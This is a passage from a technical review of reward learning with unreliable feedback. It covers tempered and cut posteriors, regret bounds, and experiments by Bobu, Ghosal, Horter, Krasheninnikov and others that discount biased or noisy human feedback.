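If the planner only finds a plan within ε of the best, the bound rises by ε. Bounding the regret under the true reward also requires adding 2F times the trusted estimate's error.

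Suppose θ is the penalty per metre and the robot can either walk 5 metres along the edge or take a detour that reduces its reward by 1. It takes the detour if its estimate of θ exceeds 0.2. At η = 0.1 the estimate is 0.286, so the robot takes the detour needlessly and loses 1 unit of reward. The two routes differ by 5 in the edge feature, so the regret bound is 5 · 0.286 = 1.43. At η = 0.01 the estimate is 0.038 and the robot loses nothing. Regret is often zero until the shift in the estimate is large enough to change the plan. Even when the robot learns from the comparisons alone, their noise pushes the estimate past 0.2 in 16% of repetitions.

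### Directions that only the suspect source informs

The bound requires curvature in every direction of θ, but trusted data often provide none in some directions. If no trusted comparison involves a flowerbed, the trusted likelihood does not vary with the flowerbed penalty, and the only curvature in that direction comes from the prior. Discounting the suspect source then reduces its influence on the penalty much less than its weight suggests.

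Suppose people do not mind the robot crossing flowerbeds, but the learner has 100 further corrections about flowerbeds alone, with a mean of 1 and the usual noise. The table gives the learner's estimate of the flowerbed penalty. The prior is flat in the second column and has a mean of 0 in the others.

| Weight η | 25 trusted comparisons about flowerbeds | No comparisons, prior standard deviation 0.5 | No comparisons, prior standard deviation 10 |
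|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

Corrections at 1% weight determine the estimate almost completely when the prior is vague. If the prior were flat, they would determine it completely at any weight above zero, and a weight of zero would give no estimate. A developer who chose η = 0.01 because it worked well for edges would have no protection for flowerbeds.

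Setting η to zero is not safe either, because the prior then determines the reward in directions that the trusted data barely constrain. If people do mind damage to their flowers, the corrections are the learner's only evidence of it. The developer can find these directions by computing the eigenvectors of the trusted curvature matrix that have small eigenvalues, and can then ask the trusted source about the ones that affect the plans being considered.

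A harmless error can become harmful in a new environment. If the robot moves to a site where the route follows an edge for 50 metres, the estimate of 0.038 implies a penalty of 1.9, and the robot now takes the detour. The shift in θ is the same, but F is ten times as large. A new site may also contain features that never varied in the trusted data, so the uncovered directions matter for the first time.

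### Other assumptions that reward learning breaks

**Adaptive queries.** Many reward learners choose each question based on earlier answers, so their data violate the assumption in the cut theorems of Frazier and Nott and of Pompe and colleagues that data are independent and identically distributed. The shift bound still holds, because it applies to any fixed set of answers. But even with a cut, if suspect answers influence which trusted questions the learner asks, they can steer it away from questions that would expose their bias.

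**Neural reward models.** Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so the best parameters are not unique, and the loss is not convex between equivalent solutions. This breaks the uniqueness assumption of the limit theorems and the curvature assumption of the shift bound. The regret bound also fails, because reward is not linear in the network's parameters. A developer can restore linearity by freezing the network and learning only its last layer. But if suspect data helped train the frozen layers, the source has already influenced which rewards the model can express.

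Adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no choice probability, so the trusted loss is flat in that direction, μ is zero, and the estimate is not unique. Fixing the constant by convention solves this problem because the constant does not affect which option is best. Rewards can also agree on every option in the training data but recommend different plans elsewhere, and no convention can settle which of them is right. Unanimous answers cause a related failure. If everyone in the trusted source picks A, the likelihood keeps rising as A's reward grows relative to the alternatives, so without a prior there is no finite trusted estimate to protect.

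**A trusted source that is also wrong.** The cut theorem assumes a correct first module. The regret bound holds even when that module is wrong, but it then measures loss using a mistaken estimate of the reward. In the earlier case where the true θ is 1 and the comparisons wrongly put it at 0, the robot at η = 0.01 walks the 5 metres along the edge. It loses nothing under the trusted-only estimate, but under the true reward it loses 4 units compared with taking the detour.

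## Experiments in which reward learners discounted a feedback source

Of the six studies described below, three adjust the rationality coefficient β to discount doubtful feedback. The other three weight a proxy reward, combine behaviours or add no discount. None uses a cut or semi-modular posterior to protect the reward parameters. The learner may decide what to discount by checking whether its own model can explain the feedback, calibrating on tasks with known rewards, using a separate bias detector, or comparing the sources with each other.

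### Feedback that the robot cannot explain

A robot can misread feedback about something its reward function leaves out. If a person twists the robot's arm to keep a coffee cup upright, but the reward function has no term for the cup's angle, the robot will attribute the twist to a feature the function does include, such as height above the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues addressed this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) by inferring β together with θ. If no θ makes the feedback a sensible choice, the posterior moves to low values of β. At those values every θ explains the feedback about equally well, so the robot learns little from it.

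This method lowers β but largely avoids the stretching problem described earlier. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the vector θ at 1, so the inferred reward can't scale up to compensate for a lower β. θ can still change direction, which may increase some reward differences by a limited amount.

In a test of the method on demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward function had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led to the right θ with a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the features measured, the posterior spread almost evenly over θ and favoured the lowest β.

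All the demonstrations in a set shared one β, so a few poor ones reduced the weight of the rest. Two people had come too close to the laptop, so the most probable β for the 12 laptop demonstrations combined was about 1, compared with about 100 for a single good demonstration. The estimate of θ was still correct.

The method failed when a feature missing from the robot's model was correlated with one in the model. From another starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed well clear of the laptop, so the robot inferred, with a high β, that people wanted to protect the laptop. The running example has the same weakness. The corrections fit their own model perfectly, so a learner that inferred β from them alone would not lower it.

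Corrections require a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues estimate a separate β for each correction from the effort behind it:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions in a push, and λ is the weight people place on saving effort. Pushing a cup straight down lowers it efficiently, so β̂ is high. Twisting the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β̂ is low.

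The robot converts β̂, together with the size of the change in features, into a probability w that its features can explain the correction. It then updates

θ_new = θ_old − a · w · (change in features),

where a controls the step size and θ holds costs instead of rewards. This amounts to tempering each correction separately, with η = w. The log-likelihood of an explainable correction is linear in θ under their approximation, so multiplying β by w would have the same effect, as it does in DemPref.

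To learn how β̂ relates to w, the researchers needed corrections whose purpose they knew. They asked 12 more people to correct a specific feature, then calculated what β̂ would have been with and without that feature in the robot's model. β̂ was significantly higher when the model contained the feature.

In the main user study, another 12 participants corrected the robot in four tasks, and the robot knew the relevant feature in two of them. Bobu and colleagues compared their method with one that always made the full update. They measured regret as the difference in features between the desired and actual trajectories, not as lost reward. When the relevant feature was missing, the discount kept the robot from learning false lessons and significantly reduced this difference (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.999). The discount couldn't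 teach the robot to hold the cup upright, because the robot had no feature for the cup's angle.

### Calibrating on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues measured β more directly in 2022. They gave people a reward function, such as points for each colour of tile in a grid, and asked for feedback based on it. Since the reward was known, the learner only had to find the β that made the feedback most probable. The researchers estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, because people may find one kind of feedback harder to give than another.

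In the simulations, calibration used four random reward functions, with five queries on each. The average error in the fitted β was about 0.05 for each feedback type. The learner then made five queries about an unknown reward function. This method corrects the noise model and may raise β as well as lower it, so it is not tempering.

Regret was scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random action. Fitting β helped most when people made many random mistakes. Its effect on systematic errors depended on the error. It reduced regret when simulated people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moment of an experience. When a simulated person had both biases, learning from demonstrations led to a regret of 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases.

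Fitting β didn't help when people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Of the biases tested, this one is closest to the running example, because the person has false beliefs about how the world works. The best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value from calibration didn't transfer well to a new one. Under strong optimism or pessimism, all the reward functions also explained the behaviour about equally badly, so the learner had little basis for choosing between them.

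The running example shows why a noise parameter is a poor substitute for a bias parameter. Suppose the learner tells the people who give corrections that edges carry no penalty, then collects calibration corrections. If those people still think the ground is slippery, the calibration corrections will average 1 instead of 0. A learner that can adjust only the noise will raise the variance of each correction from 1 to 2 to account for both the scatter and the squared bias. The 100 original corrections then have a combined precision of 50, and the joint estimate of θ is 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.89.

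The learner could instead use the same calibration data to estimate the bias. With 20 calibration corrections, its estimate of the average shift would have a standard deviation of 0.22. After subtracting this estimate, the joint estimate of θ would be correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.2 from the comparisons alone. This works only if people have the same false belief during calibration as when they give feedback about their own preferences.

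Fitting β also changes which queries the learner chooses. In simulations where the learner could choose the type of feedback, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were equally unreliable at both, and demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable. A very noisy person who can demonstrate any path will often show an uninformative one, whereas the learner can choose the two options in a comparison. When the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, using the correct values to choose queries made a large difference. In another test, where the learner assumed β = 10 for all feedback but the true values were all 1 or less, correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing queries.

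Ghosal and colleagues ran a user study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult on purpose by having participants steer across slippery ground at six steps a second, but gave them unlimited time for comparisons. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β on data from the other four. Fitting improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from a mixture of the two chosen by the learner (p = 0.0001), but not detectably from comparisons alone (p = 0.34). The p-values may be too small if the test treated the 35 trials as independent, since each person contributed five. Participants followed reward functions shown on a screen, so the study didn't test whether a fitted β remains suitable when people express their own preferences.

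*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, a 2026 study from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), also calibrates on known answers, but to set a weight on an unreliable reward model. The system has a reference model that gives each possible output y a probability p(y), and a proxy reward r(y) that may be wrong. It chooses outputs with probability

π(y) ∝ p(y)^a · exp(w · r(y)).

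The power a sharpens or flattens the reference model, and w weights the proxy reward. The system favours outputs with a high proxy reward if w is positive, ignores the proxy if w is zero, and favours outputs with a low proxy reward if w is negative. Wang and colleagues choose a and w to maximise the average true score on a small calibration set.

The formula multiplies distributions raised to powers, as tempering does, but the result is a distribution over outputs. The system doesn't infer a reward function or represent its uncertainty about one. The weights may also be negative or greater than 1.

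In one experiment, a model that answers questions about images chose among two to five options. Wang and colleagues built an artificial proxy that rewarded wrong answers at a rate they controlled. They chose the weights using 200 questions and tested them on another 4,041. Sampling from one reference model alone gave correct answers 63.4% of the time. Adding the proxy helped when it was accurate, but its best weight fell to about zero when it was right 40% of the time, roughly the accuracy of guessing on these questions. Below that, a negative weight raised accuracy again, because a proxy that usually rewards wrong answers helps rule them out. With two options, a proxy that is right 20% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time.

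A negative weight wouldn't help with the shifted corrections in the running example. At η = −0.1, the mean of θ would be about −0.67, which is further from the true value of 0 than the 0.286 at η = 0.1. Inverting a source works when its answers are mostly the reverse of the truth, but these corrections are all too high by the same amount.

A second experiment suggests that a source can receive a negative weight without being reversed. Wang and colleagues combined four language models to choose among possible solutions to school mathematics problems. When Qwen2 generated the solutions, Gemma 3 received a weight of −9.4, although the two models were about equally accurate on their own (44.1% and 43.7%). The models' errors may have overlapped, so that the weight on one partly offset the weight on another. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of correlated models to future work. The only faulty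 reward model they tested was the artificial one, and a real one may fail on kinds of question that a small calibration set doesn't cover.

### Giving each comparison its own β

If a single source contains both sound and biased answers, the learner needs to discount some of them more than others. Horter and colleagues do this with the language model described earlier, which acts as a detector of cognitive biases such as anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they receive. In their larger experiment, the formula that turned its output into a β was

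β = σ(30 · (0.4 − D)),

where D is the estimated probability that bias affected the person's choice. This is close to a filter, because D = 0.3 gives β = 0.95 and D = 0.5 gives β = 0.05.

The experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 types of bias. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the human labels, marking the biased answer as better three times as often as the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune the language model Mistral-7B, which they then tested on 2,900 new questions.

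The model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time before fine-tuning, 67.6% after fine-tuning with a β that varied between comparisons, and about 1.8% after fine-tuning with β fixed at 1. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, and neither did random values. Discarding all the labels would therefore have been much better than applying any of these uniform discounts.

A uniform discount can't help here because the biased majority is part of the only source. Let d be the reward of the sound answer minus that of the biased one. With one vote for the sound answer and three against it, the best estimate is

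d̂ = (1/β) · log(1/3).

This is −1.10 at β = 1 and −11 at β = 0.1. Tempering all the labels equally would leave it at −1.10. The biased answer has the higher reward in every case, so a model trained to maximise that reward learns to choose it.

Separate values of β can reverse the order. If the sound label has coefficient β_s and each biased label has β_b, the slope of the log-likelihood at d = 0 is

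½ · (β_s − 3β_b).

The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the estimate favours the sound answer exactly when β_s is more than three times β_b. Tempering with separate weights η_s and η_b gives the same condition. For a question like this, lowering β and tempering therefore favour the same answer, but by different amounts. With values of 0.95 and 0.05, lowering β gives an estimate of 2.5 and tempering gives 1.8.

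A uniform discount can work when there is a trusted source. If each question also had one trusted label, counted at full weight, for the sound answer, the sound answer would win with any η or β below 0.5 on the other four labels.

A smaller experiment by Horter and colleagues, with 205 questions, supports this explanation. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke bias, all the labels for a question had the same β, and accuracy was 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy rose to 54.6%. The test set had only 21 questions, but the difference was large.

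The method depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. As a rough calculation, suppose the detector correctly identifies the biased answer in a share q of questions and gives each label a β near 1 or near 0. The average β is then about q for sound labels and 1 − q for biased ones. If the reward model can't distinguish the questions the detector got wrong, it will learn to favour sound answers only when q > 3(1 − q), which requires an accuracy above 75%. The table gives this threshold alongside the results for different mixtures of labels.

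| Biased labels per sound label | Accuracy, β fixed at 1 | Accuracy, β set for each comparison | Detector accuracy needed (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% | 83% |

The detector was right 82.2% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied greatly by type of bias. With three biased labels for every sound label, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-β model for each of the 21 types on which the detector was more than 85% accurate. For the four types on which the detector was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one percentage point. The detector was less than 80% accurate on all the types with almost no gain, which fits the calculation.

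Performance with a fixed β was already near zero, so a poor detector could hardly have made it worse, although Horter and colleagues are reassured that it didn't. The untuned model averaged 42.4%, which suggests that fine-tuning probably did serious damage on the types that the detector couldn't recognise.

They also tested noisier detectors by adding random errors to the scores, which reduced accuracy from 83% to 57%. They then divided the average gap in β on questions the detector got right by the average gap on questions it got wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, and because it stayed above 1, they conclude that the method tolerates noise well. However, they didn't retrain any models with the noisier weights. A ratio of 1 is too low a threshold when biased labels outnumber sound ones, and by the calculation above, a detector with 57% accuracy would fail if they did so by three to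 one.

Some of the method's accuracy came from trusted data. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias type to find the types on which the detector was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They also chose the threshold and steepness for which β best separated labels known to be sound from those known to be biased. This took far less annotation than labelling the whole training set would.

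Accuracy also improved with Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% before fine-tuning to 60.0% after it. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of common misconceptions, changed by only half a point for Mistral-7B. But every question in the training data had a correct answer and a recognisable bias, which makes detection much easier than in ordinary preference data, where people can reasonably disagree.

### When the sources conflict

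A learner may know that two sources disagree without knowing which is wrong. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but keeps choosing cake. One method infers from her words that she prefers toast and another from her actions that she prefers cake, so at least one method is confidently wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the learner should respond with a broader distribution over rewards instead of multiplying the likelihoods.

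The researchers assume that the learner will keep asking questions while it acts. A broad distribution over rewards helps it ask about what is still uncertain and avoid actions that would make a plausible reward impossible to achieve later. If the distribution is too broad, though, the learner will be too cautious to do anything useful. The researchers try to balance these needs with four requirements, for two input reward functions that are linear in features.

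**Mixtures of the two inputs.** An error may affect one feature and not another, so the distribution should give significant probability to every reward function that takes each feature's weight from either input. Ten features can give 1,024 combinations. A tempered normal posterior gives all of them some probability, but often very little. Suppose the running example had several independent features, each with a comparison estimate of 0 and a correction estimate of 1. At η = 0.1, the true reward would be about 1,800 times less probable for each feature on which the corrections were right instead of the comparisons. Tempering both sources to a precision of 5 would help, because each feature's posterior density at 0 and at 1 would then be 29% of its peak.

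The true trade-off between two features may lie between those implied by the two inputs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her past purchases suggest the $1 flight and her request suggests the $9 one, but she might prefer one of the middle options, so the assistant should consider all four and ask her. Tempering does well here because it favours trade-offs between those implied by the inputs, although a fixed η may concentrate the posterior on a small part of that range.

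**Agreement about behaviour.** If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. When two linear reward functions have the same best plan, any weighted average of them has that best plan, so a tempered posterior centred on such an average will lead to it. But tempering also widens the posterior, which may give more probability to rewards with a different best plan. The strictest version of this requirement is that every reward in the distribution must lead to the behaviour on which the inputs agree. A normal posterior generally fails this at any η because it excludes no reward.

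**Balance between behaviours** requires that rewards from the distribution lead to each input's behaviour about equally often. In the earlier example of a 5-metre edge, the robot takes the detour if θ exceeds 0.2. At full weight, almost the whole posterior favours the detour. The share falls to 69% at η = 0.1 and to exactly half at η = 0.0625. If the edge were 50 metres long, 84% of the posterior at η = 0.0625 would favour the detour, so an η that balances behaviour in one place may not do so in another.

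A learner that doubted both sources would have to temper both. In the running example, where only one source is tempered, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(25 + 100η). This never exceeds the 0.2 from the comparisons alone, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the sources are. Conflict between the sources can therefore widen the posterior only by influencing the choice of η.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which combines behaviours instead of reward parameters. It builds on inverse reward design, a method that treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer wants. If the true reward parameters are θ*, the probability that the designer writes θ̃ is taken to be proportional to

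exp(θ* · F(θ̃)),

where F(θ̃) lists the expected feature totals when a system optimises θ̃ in the training environment. A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward function that produces good behaviour there. MIRD assumes that each input reward produces nearly optimal behaviour for a different task, and looks for rewards that fit behaviours between the two.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used theory and tests in a toy environment to compare MIRD and a variant, MIRD-IF, with simpler methods that place probability on reward parameters between the inputs. Every method had to trade caution against informativeness. They recommend MIRD when the system must act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution includes the true reward, as when the system will move to a new environment.

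By contrast, Baur and colleagues' 2026 method, MAVRL, multiplies the likelihoods of four feedback types without weighting them, which corresponds to η = 1 in the running example. They note that a learner could infer the noise settings instead of assuming them.

When the models are right, this joint inference has clear advantages over learning a reward from each feedback type separately and averaging the results. In Baur and colleagues' comparison, MAVRL scored 100 in a grid world with a cliff and 94 in a simulated moon landing, while averaging scored 55 and 60. A score of 100 matches the performance of behaviour trained on the true reward. Averaging can mix incompatible scales, and it loses information about how much certainty each source provides about different parts of the reward.

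The tests used severely wrong noise settings. The learner assumed β = 5 for comparisons when the true value was 0.01, and β = 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1. In two of the grid worlds, only faulty demonstrations did much damage. In a third, they reduced performance to 77% of normal. Making all four feedback types faulty at once reduced performance to 43%, 50% and 56% of normal in the three worlds, which in the first two was no worse than faulty demonstrations alone. Each average came from only ten runs and has a wide margin of error.

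The demonstrations may have done more damage partly because each grid world had only one, with no others to offset its errors, whereas random errors in 64 comparisons tend to cancel out. If so, the good results with faulty comparisons may not carry over to a shared bias, which wouldn't cancel out however many people answered. Using more types of feedback isn't always better when feedback is limited. With 64 pieces of feedback in total, using all four types scored 62 in the cliff world, while the best pair scored 99.

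### Two-step learning without a cut on the reward

Calibration on known rewards resembles a cut, but it protects β rather than the reward parameter θ. Ghosal and colleagues estimate β from calibration feedback and hold it fixed while they infer θ. Under full Bayes, the later feedback would also revise β. Their method blocks that influence, although it uses a single estimate of β instead of a distribution. The later feedback still informs θ as strongly as the fitted β allows. Bobu and colleagues' method for corrections similarly estimates β̂ from the person's effort before it updates θ. A cut that protected the reward would estimate θ first and β second.
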